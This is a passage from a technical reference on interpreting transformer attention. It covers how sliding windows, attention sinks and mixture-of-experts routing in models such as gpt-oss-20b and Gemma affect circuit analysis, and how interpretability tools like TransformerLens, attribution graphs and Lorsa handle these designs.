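Running every patch twice takes a lot of compute in a model with 1,536 heads, so researchers will want to shortlist heads. Gradients are a reasonable way to find heads with large fixed-routing effects, but they would miss the head in the two-expert example. Splitting the router scores by head can help find such heads, at least those that influence a router directly. Removing a head is likely to cause a switch if it contributes more than the whole margin, as the head in the example did (0.10 against 0.05).

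## What a sliding window does to heads and to the paths between them

Unlike shared keys and values or expert routing, a sliding window changes only the mask, which determines the positions that a head can attend to. In a local layer with window $w$, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j=\max(0,\,i-w+1)}^{i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=\max(0,\,i-w+1)}^{i} e^{s_{il}}} .$$

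The scores $s_{ij}$ and the QK and OV matrices have the same form as in a global layer, and only the limits of the two sums differ. The window includes the current token, so a head in a local layer of gpt-oss-20b sees 127 earlier tokens. (The formula leaves out that model's learned sink term, which comes up below.)

### The same weights under two masks

Suppose a head's QK circuit gives a score of 8 to a token 300 positions back and a score of 0 to 400 other tokens. In a global layer, the first token receives $e^8/(e^8+400)$, or 88%, of the attention, so the head mostly copies that token. In a local layer with a 128-token window, a head with the same weights can't attend to it. The 128 visible tokens all score 0, so each receives 0.8% of the attention and the head writes the average of their values.

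A QK matrix therefore describes which tokens a head would match if it could attend to them. In a local layer, some of those matches never happen. A high score for a distant token isn't evidence of a hidden ability either, because training adjusts a head's scores only for tokens inside the window and so has never shaped this head's response to a token 300 positions back.

With rotary position encoding, a head's effective QK matrix depends on the distance between the two tokens. A local head in gpt-oss-20b uses only the matrices for distances 0 to 127, so an analyst who examines it at a distance of 300 is looking at a matrix that the model never applies.

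In Gemma 3, the two types of layer also rotate queries and keys at different speeds. Google DeepMind's report on the model gives a base frequency of 10,000 for local layers and 1 million for global ones, and a higher base means slower rotation. With the local base, the slowest pair of coordinates turns by about 7 degrees across the 1,024-token window. Over 131,072 tokens it would make more than two full turns, so a match that relied on it would repeatedly strengthen and weaken with distance. With the global base, the same pair turns by less than 10 degrees over that distance. Code that computes distance-dependent QK matrices for Gemma 3 has to use the right base for each layer, and a difference between a local and a global head at the same distance may come partly from the rotation.

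### How far stacked local layers reach

A local layer can pass on information from beyond its own window if an earlier layer has already moved that information closer. With a window of 4, position 20 gathers information as follows:

| Local layers so far | Farthest position read in this layer | What that position already contains | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | position 17 only | 3 tokens back |
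| 2 | 17 | positions 14 to 17 | 6 tokens back |
| 3 | 17 | positions 11 to 17 | 9 tokens back |

Each local layer adds $w-1$ positions to the reach, so $L$ local layers reach $L(w-1)$ tokens back. Yang (2026) proves this in *Post-Boundary Bridge* and adds that a single global layer extends the reach to the whole preceding text, for that layer and all later ones.

The 12 local layers of gpt-oss-20b would reach 12 × 127 = 1,524 tokens on their own. Covering the model's longest context of 131,072 tokens with such layers would take 1,033 of them. The global layers remove this limit, but only for information that exists when they run. A result that the model computes just after a global layer has to wait for the next one before it can travel any distance. Yang distinguishes these two things, the inputs that can affect a position and how soon a new result can move. For circuits, the second is often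 the tighter limit:

| Model | Window | Local layers between global ones | How far a new result can travel before the next global layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 128 | 1 | 127 tokens |
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,095 tokens |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,024 | 5 | 5,115 tokens |

The formula gives the longest possible path, which the model may not use. Every step in a relay needs a head that attends to the right position and copies the right content. If each of three successive heads gives half its attention to the relevant token and otherwise copies it perfectly, an eighth of the signal arrives.

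One of Yang's experiments suggests that long relays matter little once a model has global layers. It compares two local patterns in 20-layer models with 205 million parameters. One is an ordinary 128-token window. The other divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and lets only the first half of each block see back into the previous one, so each additional layer extends the reach by just 64 tokens. The models had to pick out a token from earlier in the text, with four candidates to choose from:

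| Layers | Perplexity | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 local, ordinary window | 23.31 | 54.3% |
| 20 local, blocks | 24.05 | 46.8% |
| 15 local and 5 global, ordinary window | 21.29 | 76.5% |
| 15 local and 5 global, blocks | 21.27 | 81.3% |
| 20 global | 21.52 | 69.8% |

The pattern with the longer reach does better when all layers are local, but when every fourth layer is global, the shorter-reach pattern does better on retrieval and equally well on perplexity. The five models are small, but all had the same data, data order and training schedule, so these comparisons are much less confounded than most comparisons between released models.

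### Composition and patching under a window

Composition scores don't account for the attention mask. In query composition, the later head reads the earlier head's output at the query position, which is always visible. In key and value composition, it reads that output at the source position, which must be inside the later head's window. A high key-composition score for a local head in gpt-oss-20b therefore describes a path of at most 127 positions. Two local heads chained by value composition form a virtual head that reaches back at most 254 positions.

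A sliding window also limits how far an intervention spreads within a layer. Changing a value at position $j$ in a local layer of gpt-oss-20b affects the group's output only at $j$ and the next 127 positions in that layer. Blocking a local head's attention to a token 500 positions back has no effect, because the token is already outside the head's window. Half of the model's 1,536 query heads are in local layers, so 768 heads can be ruled out as direct readers of a source that far away before any experiment. These heads may still be part of the circuit, because they could help prepare the keys at the source or process what a global head has fetched.

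### Induction when the repeat is far away

In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the window restricts the induction head but not the previous-token head. If the second "Ada" comes $d$ tokens after the first, "Lovelace" is $d-1$ positions back, and a local head can attend to it only if $d \le w$. The limit is 128 tokens in gpt-oss-20b and 1,024 in Gemma 3. For longer gaps, the induction head has to be in a global layer. One local layer followed by one global layer is enough for the whole circuit, and the layers of gpt-oss-20b repeat this pattern throughout.

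Induction by query composition is harder to implement in a model with sliding windows because both heads have to attend back across the whole gap, so both need to be in global layers.

Local layers could in principle handle a distant repeat by relaying information through the positions in between. Those positions would have to store the fact that "Lovelace" followed "Ada" and pass it on before anything in the text indicated that "Ada" would return. They would have to do the same for many other pairs of words, since any of them might be repeated, and each key-value head in gpt-oss-20b can read only 64 dimensions of a token. A general relay over thousands of tokens therefore seems unlikely.

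A relay is more plausible once the text has made clear which information will be needed. Suppose a question near the end of a long document asks for Ada's surname. A global head copies "Lovelace" from the beginning of the document into the residual stream at the question. Fifty tokens later, a local head copies it from there into the answer. Ablating the local head removes the surname from the answer, so a researcher could mistake it for a long-range retrieval head, even though it never attended more than 50 tokens back.

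An experimenter can detect this by running the model on a document with a different surname, then patching the residual stream at the question, between the two layers, from that run into the original one. If the answer changes although the original passage stays the same, the local head was reading information that another head had already copied to the question.

### Short prompts and the Gemma-2-2B survey

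If a text has no more than $w$ tokens, every earlier token is inside the window, and a local layer computes exactly what a global layer with the same weights would. The John-and-Mary sentence has fewer than 20 tokens. An experiment on it can find the right heads and describe correctly what they do there, but it can't show which of them would be unable to attend to the names in a longer text, where the names fall outside the window.

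How short a prompt must be to fit inside the window depends on the model. A system message and a few worked examples can easily exceed gpt-oss-20b's 128-token window, while almost every prompt in the circuit literature fits inside Gemma 2's.

The most complete survey of heads in a model with windows has this problem. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, examined all 208 query heads of Gemma-2-2B on 2 million tokens of web text. For each head, they measured the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind. They used these averages to predict the head's output from which tokens are present, ignoring their order. They ranked the heads by how far their actual output departed from the prediction, because a large departure suggests that a head responds to the particular context.

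Four of the 15 highest-ranked heads are induction heads. The survey doesn't sort heads by layer type, but Gemma 2 alternates between the two, starting with a local layer, so the layer numbers are enough:

| Head | Rank by departure | Induction score | Layer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 0 | 3 | 0.94 | global |
| Layer 4, head 4 | 7 | 0.33 | local |
| Layer 17, head 3 | 8 | 0.37 | global |
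| Layer 22, head 4 | 11 | 0.35 | local |

The induction score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct position when a sequence of random tokens repeats. By far the strongest induction head is in a global layer. That would fit the model needing it for distant repeats, but it is weak evidence, because half of the layers are global and there was a 50% chance of this anyway. The survey's inputs were also only 512 tokens long, an eighth of Gemma 2's 4,096-token window, so the window didn't restrict any of the 208 heads. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether the two local heads do a different job from the two global ones.

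A longer input could show how the window affects these heads. Gemma 2 accepts 8,192 tokens, so 5,000 tokens of unrelated text would fit between the two copies of a random sequence. The heads in layers 4 and 22 must then score zero, because the first copy is outside their window. The test would show whether the global heads keep their scores, whether the model still continues the sequence, and whether heads that were idle on short inputs become active. As a control, the experimenter could put the same 5,000 tokens before both copies. The input would be equally long but the gap short, so any difference between the two versions would come from distance. Ordinary text would be a poor substitute for repeated sequences, because on individual tokens of web text the strongest induction head ranks 203rd of 208 heads in how far it departs from its prediction.

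The method would need a change before it could be applied to gpt-oss-20b. Its prediction spreads a head's attention over all the tokens in the text, regardless of position. On a 512-token input, a local head in gpt-oss-20b can attend to at most a quarter of them. The mask alone would make the head depart from the prediction, so local heads could rise in the ranking without doing anything that depends on context. Computing the prediction from only the visible tokens would avoid this.

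The logic circuit that *A Implies B* found in Gemma-2-9B is correct for the short problems it was tested on, but it probably isn't the circuit that would solve the same problem in a long document. If the study numbers layers from zero, the example heads that find the relevant fact and choose the variable to write, (26,12) and (30,9), are in local layers. The test prompts fit inside the window. With 5,000 tokens between the facts and the question, neither head could attend to the facts, and the model would have to use other heads or fail.

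### Where long-range heads form

The mask guarantees that a head which attends thousands of tokens back is in a global layer, but not that such heads develop. To find out whether they do, and how quickly, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. One design had only global layers. Three alternated global layers with local layers whose windows were 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Three others alternated global layers with recurrent layers, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state. All designs used grouped-query attention, the same data and a context of 16,000 tokens. The main comparison covered four sizes, from 15 million to 104 million parameters excluding embeddings, each trained on between 100 and 1,000 tokens per parameter.

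All the designs predicted ordinary text about equally well. They differed on a version of perplexity that concentrates on predictions that depend on distant text. The model with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued.

To explain this, Qiao and colleagues took the two strongest retrieval heads in their 104-million-parameter models after training on 200 tokens per parameter, and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. In most designs, the heads soon concentrated their attention on the item they had to find. In the model with the 2,048-token window, their attention stayed spread out, and their query and key weights took longer to approach their final values.

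Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". If the window already contains nearly everything that helps predict the next token, training does little to make global heads attend farther back. They measured how strongly a trained Llama-3.1-8B depends on tokens at each distance. Its sensitivity was considerable between 512 and 2,048 tokens and flat beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore leaves very little useful text outside it for global heads to attend to, much less than a 512-token window does.

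This is the cleanest evidence on window size, because the three models with windows were designed to differ in nothing else. Its main limit is scale. The tracing covers two heads per model and stops at about 21 billion tokens, when the heads in the wide-window model were still developing. If a small or briefly trained model lacks a retrieval head, the head may therefore just not have formed yet. Released models are trained on far more text, and the convergence at longer training suggests that the delay may have disappeared by the time anyone analyses them.

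Qiao and colleagues ran two further experiments on where long-range information enters. In the first, they trained simple classifiers to identify a hidden item from the residual stream at the last token. Accuracy rose almost only at global layers in the middle of the network. In the second, they limited either the global layers or the remaining layers of a trained model to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the global layers made long-range prediction much worse, while limiting the others made little difference. The small effect of limiting the other layers is informative only for the recurrent designs, because the local layers in the models with windows never saw more than 2,048 tokens anyway.

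The first half is evidence about relays. These models have 18 layers, nine of them global. Nine layers limited to 2,048 tokens can still relay information across 9 × 2,047 = 18,423 positions, more than the context the models were trained on. By the reach formula, all the text was still accessible, yet performance collapsed. The models had learned to fetch distant information in one step and couldn't switch to relaying it through several layers, which they had never needed to do.

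Qiao and colleagues also tried removing the rotary encoding from the global layers of the model with the 128-token window. On tests that hide items in long texts, the accuracy of a model with 0.66 billion total parameters rose from 65.9% to 82.3%, while a model with only global layers scored 67.1%. Accuracy on short tasks hardly changed. This design would also be easier to analyse, because without rotation a single QK matrix, the product of a global head's query and key matrices, describes how the head matches tokens at any distance.

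### Global heads that attend nearby

A head in a global layer can attend to distant text but doesn't have to. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the global layers of models that mix two kinds of attention with those of models that don't. In the mixed models, global layers gave a larger share of their attention to the most recent tokens, in every language and at every depth. The paper suggests that the few global layers in these models may handle some local tasks.

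This finding may not apply to gpt-oss or Gemma 3, because the mixed models in the study combine global layers with recurrent ones, not with sliding windows. A recurrent layer has no exact record of the previous few tokens, so a global layer has to handle tasks such as copying the last word. A local layer with a sliding window can look up the last word itself, so there is less need for global heads to do it. In a separate analysis, Bandarkar and colleagues also found that the two models with sliding windows resembled ordinary ones. The similarity between their representations of the same sentence in two languages changed smoothly, whereas in models with recurrent layers it changed abruptly around the global layers.

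The pairs of models differ in other ways too:

| Model with recurrent layers | Compared with | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | nine months newer and larger, with unknown differences in training |
| OLMo-Hybrid | OLMo-3-7B | same data recipe, but OLMo 3 has three sliding-window layers for each global one |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Ring-mini-2.0 | same base model, converted by distillation before later training |
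| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Granite-4.0-Micro | same data recipe, other controls unknown |

A pattern that appears in all four pairs is unlikely to come from any one of these differences, but it is still weak evidence about models whose other layers use windows. The direct way to study those models is to run them on long texts and record how far back each global head attends, because the layer type gives only a head's maximum range. Some models also mix local and global heads within one layer, as one of Qiao and colleagues' variants does, so an analyst has to record the type of each head.

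### Attention sinks when the first token is out of sight

In older designs, a head attends to the first token when the text contains nothing that the head responds to. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) links this behaviour to the residual stream in models without windows. It reports that the vector at the first token grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length in the early layers, and that heads begin to use the token as a sink at about the same depth. In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first feed-forward layer writes at that token kept the vector close to normal size and reduced the share of heads using the token as a sink from 85–100% to zero.

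A local head cannot attend to the first token once the text is longer than its window, which in gpt-oss-20b happens from position 128 on. In Gemma 3, where attention weights must sum to one, an idle local head must then attend to tokens inside the window. It may attend mostly to a punctuation mark or the current token, or spread its attention evenly, and in each case it may write something to the residual stream. Zeroing an apparently idle local head may therefore do more damage than zeroing an idle global one.

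The learned sink term in gpt-oss lets a head write almost nothing without any such token. If $b$ is the head's learned number, its attention weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}},$$

where the sum runs over the visible tokens. The effect of the same $b$ depends on how many tokens the head can see. Take $e^b = 128$ and a head that gives every visible token a score of 0. In a local layer with a full window, the weights sum to 128/256, so the head writes half of what it otherwise would. In a global layer with 12,800 visible tokens, they sum to 99%, and the sink term hardly matters. To stay quiet in a long text, a global head has to give irrelevant tokens lower scores or find a token that serves as a sink.

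This makes it plausible that global heads in gpt-oss still use the first token as a sink, and the model does show such sinks. However, the usual measure depends on the mask, which makes it hard to compare the two types of layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as using a sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention, averaged over all positions in the text. In a local layer of gpt-oss, only the first 128 positions can attend to the first token, so in a text of $T$ tokens the average is at most $128/T$. For any text longer than 426 tokens, no local head can reach 30%. A plot of sinks by layer would then alternate between zero at local layers and higher values at global ones, even if the heads in both were equally idle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues remark that gpt-oss has a sink pattern of its own, but on long texts an alternation between layer types would be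 evidence about the mask, not about the heads. Two ways to avoid the problem are to average only over positions that can attend to the first token, or to add up each head's weights in gpt-oss to see how much went to the learned term.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, changed the sinks by intervening earlier in the model. After one layer had finished, they redistributed the variation in the residual stream at all positions among its main directions, keeping the directions themselves, the average over tokens and the total variation unchanged. That layer's attention had already been computed, so the edit could affect only later layers. In gpt-oss, it strengthened the sink in a later global layer on all 30 new prompts. It raised their measure of sink strength by 0.056 more than random edits of the same size did. A direction estimated from half of the data had nearly the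 same effect.

In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the corresponding edits weakened later sinks by 0.008 and 0.015, respectively. The contrast with gpt-oss can't be attributed to windows or the learned sink term, because gpt-oss also differs from these models in its training data, and Yang and Song estimated the edit direction separately for each model. They also found that the effect depends on which layer they edit, because later layers rotate the change before it reaches the attention scores.

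A change in the residual stream can alter an attention sink several layers later without affecting the distant text. Suppose patching a local head makes a global retrieval head copy less. The patch may have removed something the retrieval head uses to match the item, or it may have raised that head's score for the first token. Recording the retrieval head's scores for the item and the first token before and after the patch can distinguish these explanations.

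## Which analysis tools have been adapted, and what they still assume

A tool can run on a model without accounting for its design, because it only has to load the weights and activations. For example, code can score two tokens 300 positions apart for a local head of gpt-oss-20b without raising an error, even though the head cannot attend across that distance. To account for the design, a tool has to produce results that respect shared keys and values, the selection of experts and the limits of each window.

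### Libraries that expose activations

TransformerLens has two ways of loading a model. The older one, HookedTransformer, contains its own code for every architecture. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, any difference between that code and the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs. The newer one, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's code and attaches hooks to it through an adapter for each architecture. By its own count, TransformerLens supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* includes adapters for Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

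TransformerLens' TransformerBridge lets users read and change queries, keys, values, attention scores and attention weights. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives queries, keys and values the same shape, with one entry per head. But Hugging Face's code for gpt-oss-20b computes 64 queries and only 8 keys and 8 values at each position, so that shape can't be right for keys and values unless they have been repeated. Printing the shape before choosing an index would show whether they have.

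Expert layers are harder to control. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module* describes a wrapper with hooks for the layer's input, output and router scores, the last "for inspection". The wrapper receives the scores with the finished output, after the experts have run, so editing them at that hook is unlikely to change which experts the model uses. To fix the routing, an experimenter has to intervene on the router itself, before the experts run.

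Individual experts can also lack their own hooks. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe module*, Qwen3-30B-A3B stores the weights of all 128 experts in a layer in large three-dimensional arrays rather than as separate modules. To remove expert 69, as Lu and colleagues did, a researcher can record the layer's input, recompute that expert's weighted output from its slice of the arrays, and subtract the result at the output hook.

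For local layers, the mask normally comes from Hugging Face's code, but some of the bridge's wrappers recompute attention to offer hooks at each stage. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes one for models with ALiBi, an alternative to rotary encoding. A similar wrapper for gpt-oss would have to reproduce both the window and the learned sink term. A user can check whether it does by comparing the logits of the wrapped and original models on a text of about 500 tokens. A text of fewer than 128 tokens would not reveal a missing window, though it could reveal a missing sink term.

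With nnsight, the main alternative, users refer to parts of the model by their names in the model's own code instead of through a standard set of hooks. They can read or replace the inputs and outputs of these parts while the model runs. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring how language models work internally, uses nnsight for gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. If the code has a separate router module that passes its selection to the experts, users can replace that selection before the experts use it, as fixed routing requires. Anything computed inside a module, such as one expert's share of a joint calculation, is harder to reach.

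Both libraries let a careful experimenter carry out most of the interventions in this reference. Users still have to decide whether a patch should affect one head or a whole group, and whether later routers can reselect experts after the patch. Those who reuse a script written for GPT-2 usually make both choices by default.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph goes further than a library, because it proposes a circuit for a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. The procedure has four steps:

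1. Train transcoders to imitate the feed-forward layers. A transcoder computes many features from a layer's input, of which only a few are active at once, and each active feature adds a fixed vector to the output. The features of a *cross-layer* transcoder can also write to the outputs of later layers.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the active features, the attention weights, and the error that each transcoder leaves at each position.
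3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features, the errors and the token embeddings, so each of these has a definite direct effect on it.
4. Draw these effects as arrows and remove the weak ones.

Suppose a source feature with activation $\alpha$ writes the vector $\phi$ at position $j$, and a target feature at position $i$ reads the direction $r$. The part of the arrow that passes through head $h$ alone is

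$$\alpha\, A_{ij}^h\; r^\top W_O^h W_V^g\, \phi .$$

An attribution graph needs no adaptation to show correctly what heads copy when they share values or use sliding windows. The formula already combines each query head's own output matrix with the group's value matrix, and $A_{ij}^h$ is zero for tokens outside a local head's window.

An attribution graph does not explain why the heads attended where they did. If two positions have no arrow between them in some layer, the heads may have given the earlier token a low score, or the mask may have blocked it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that the graphs are useless for many prompts because they don't explain attention. Their example is a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" on the earlier token raised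 the logit of "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that token, which is the interesting part of induction.

The open-source library circuit-tracer builds such graphs. Neuronpedia reports that version 0.3.1 added Gemma 3 through nnsight, and that users can add other Hugging Face models by writing a short mapping. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. It describes the nnsight option as experimental, slower and possibly incomplete. The PyPI package comes from a fork, a copy that someone maintains outside the official project. The page is reasonable evidence that a transcoder for gpt-oss-20b exists, but users should check the official repository before relying on support for it.

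### What a transcoder on an expert layer leaves out

A transcoder for gpt-oss-20b has to imitate a layer that contains a router and 32 experts:

$$\sum_{n \in S} p_n E_n(m) \;\approx\; \sum_f \alpha_f(m)\, \phi_f .$$

The left side depends on the selection $S$. The right side has one list of features for the whole layer and no router, so a graph built on it has no nodes for router scores or experts. If a head changed the answer by raising an expert's router score above the selection threshold, the graph can only show the head acting on some features.

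The sizes of the arrows are a more serious problem. As the two-expert example showed, gradients miss the effect of a switch. The arrows are computed from the features active on the original prompt, so they describe small changes around it and leave out the switch, even if the transcoder's features and error node together reproduce the layer's output perfectly on that prompt. Recomputing the features after removing the head would help only if the transcoder had learned to change its output at almost exactly the point where the router switches experts. With ordinary ReLU features, the transcoder's output changes continuously, so it could at best approximate the jump with a steep slope.

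A simple test could show how much this matters. For every token in a text sample, an experimenter would record the routing margin of the last selected expert and the transcoder's error. If the errors are largest where margins are small, the transcoder is least reliable on the tokens where a head can most easily change the routing.

Training one transcoder per expert and keeping the original router would preserve the selection of experts. The graph could then show a head's effect on the router scores separately from its effect on the chosen experts' inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, this approach would require 768 transcoders. The average expert receives only an eighth of the tokens, so each transcoder would need about eight times as much text to get the same number of examples.

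Using the experts' own neurons as nodes takes less work, because every neuron belongs to a known expert. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tried this on mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It built neuron-level attribution graphs for 23 short prompts, including code, arithmetic and factual recall, and added up the influence of the neurons in each expert. The influence was spread unevenly across experts. In a handful of graphs that the researchers inspected by hand, a few neurons from a single expert seemed to combine into a feature, and the same expert could contain several unrelated features. This agrees with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts serve several purposes, although the paper calls the work preliminary.

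Routing alone makes influence look concentrated in a few experts. The Gini index measures unevenness from 0 (equal shares) to nearly 1 (one expert has everything). If a token goes to 8 of 256 experts and all eight matter equally, the index across the 256 is 0.97. Comparing influence among only the experts that ran is more informative.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misstate the path of a computation. Suppose a feature in layer 5 detects a clock time, which changes the routing in layer 9, and the newly selected expert promotes digits. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one layer-5 feature that writes "promote digits" directly into layer 9's output. Training favours this shortcut because one active feature is sparser than two. The resulting graph predicts the right token but omits the routing step, so a reader would wrongly conclude that blocking the expert has no effect.

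There is still little direct evidence of such errors. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later one. There were hints that the transcoders divide the work differently from the circuit researchers had already identified. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, also acknowledge that a transcoder is only assumed to work like the layer it replaces, and that this assumption sometimes fails. Neither result concerns expert layers, where a transcoder bypasses more computation.

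### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues' answer to the missing attention patterns is to split attention scores among features. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $\phi_r$ with activations $\alpha_r$, plus a bias and an error. Because the score is linear in the query token's stream and in the key token's stream, it becomes a sum over pairs:

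$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{r,u} \alpha_r(i)\,\alpha_u(j)\; \phi_r^\top W_{QK}^h\, \phi_u \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which query-token features matched which key-token features. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, the feature "Mary" on the query side matched "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side separately matched "name of an aunt or uncle" on the key side. The mixed pairs contributed little. So these heads were doing both literal induction and a looser match by meaning.

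To find which heads carry a given arrow, Kamath and colleagues also compute head loadings, each head's share of the arrow. This is difficult when the two features are several layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. In a model with gpt-oss-20b's 64 heads per layer, a signal that crosses three layers and can pass through one head or none in each has 65³ routes, about 275,000. They avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one attention layer. But this means giving up transcoders, so arrows through the feed-forward layers depend on gradients again. In a mixture-of-experts model, those gradients would hold only for the experts that ran.

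The formula was developed for ordinary attention and needs changes to handle rotary encoding and normalisation. For a model with grouped keys, rotary encoding and QK normalisation, the matrix in the middle becomes $(W_Q^h)^\top D_q R_{j-i} D_k W_K^g$, and each term must be divided by the recorded sizes $\rho$ of the query and the key. The new matrix is easy to compute, but its interpretation changes in three ways.

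**Shared keys.** All heads in a group share the vector $W_K^g \phi_u$. Kamath and colleagues tested their account of "Aunt Sally" by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on the "Sally" token, but only inside the QK circuits of selected heads. The model then suggested typical aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". In gpt-oss-20b, the same edit would require a separate copy of the shared key for each selected head, as in TransformerLens' ungrouped setting.

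**QK normalisation.** A feature can lower a score even if its term in the sum is zero. In the earlier example, with query (1, 0) and key (6, 8), a feature that supplies only the key's second coordinate has a term of zero, yet removing it would raise the score from 0.85 to 1.41. An analyst can't identify such features from the list of pairs, but can find them by removing each feature in turn and recomputing $\rho$.

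**Windows.** The sum over feature pairs explains a token's score, but the attention that token gets also depends on the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. Suppose a token scores 5 and all the others score 0. In a full gpt-oss window with 127 competitors, the token gets 54% of the attention (ignoring the learned sink term). In a global layer with 12,799 competitors, it gets 1%, although the list of feature pairs is the same. An adapted tool should therefore show the score next to the total for all visible tokens and, for gpt-oss, the sink term.

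Backup heads also affect these tests. Kamath and colleagues had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. This suggests that, when not frozen, later heads changed where they attended and partly offset the edits.

### Low-rank sparse attention

QK attributions keep the model's own heads and describe their inputs in terms of features. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train thousands of small units to reproduce an attention layer's output from its input. A unit reads one direction $w_v$ from each token and writes one direction $w_o$:

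$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, w_v^\top x_j, \qquad \text{output} = z_i\, w_o .$$

Only the units with the largest $z_i$ write at a given position. Units share QK circuits because giving each unit its own small QK circuit worked badly. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads. For each layer, He and colleagues trained about 32,000 units that shared 256 QK circuits, with 128 units writing at each position.

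Lorsa's units can be much more specific than attention heads. For example, three units respond to the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Language models could describe Lorsa's units in Pythia-160M about as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in the other 15.

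Lorsa makes no adjustment for the shared keys and values in grouped-query models. He and colleagues deliberately use the same design for these models as for any other, and report that this does no harm on Pythia-160M or Llama-3.1-8B. But Pythia-160M doesn't share keys and values, and a good fit to Llama shows only that the units produce roughly the right output, possibly from different information than the layer uses. The eight value matrices in a Llama-3.1-8B layer read at most 1,024 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, while Lorsa's 32,000 units can together read all 4,096. If a direction that the value matrices can't read usually varies with one that they can, a unit may learn to read the wrong one and still predict the output well.

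An analyst can easily check for this by projecting each unit's $w_v$ onto the subspace that the layer's value matrices read. Any component outside that subspace has no counterpart in the model. The same test works for keys. The published parameter counts also do not account for the sharing. He and colleagues give the original Llama layer 64 million parameters, which would be correct if it had 32 separate key-value heads. It has eight, so the same counting method gives 40 million.

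A test by He and colleagues suggests that Lorsa would be more faithful to the model if it kept the original QK circuits. They trained Lorsa both with new QK circuits and with the original ones held fixed. The units failed to explain 11.3% of the layer's variance when the new circuits were trained from a random start, 11.2% when training started from the original circuits, and 12.4% when the originals stayed fixed. He and colleagues conclude that the trained circuits capture something that the originals do not. But an increase of about one percentage point seems small, given that units with the original circuits attend exactly as the model's heads do, shared keys included.

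Lorsa also has problems unrelated to sharing. Most units never become active, and early attempts to find units that compose through queries or keys failed, so the method hasn't yet recovered anything like the full induction circuit. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes starting the units in the directions that each original head uses, which should leave fewer inactive. Its published procedure assumes that every head has its own value matrix and that the heads' combined width equals that of the residual stream, neither of which is true of gpt-oss-20b.

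### Complete replacement models on Qwen3-1.7B

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to build complete replacement models, in which Lorsa units replace the attention layers and transcoder features replace the feed-forward layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate attribution graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Each Lorsa unit is a separate node in the graph, and selecting one shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

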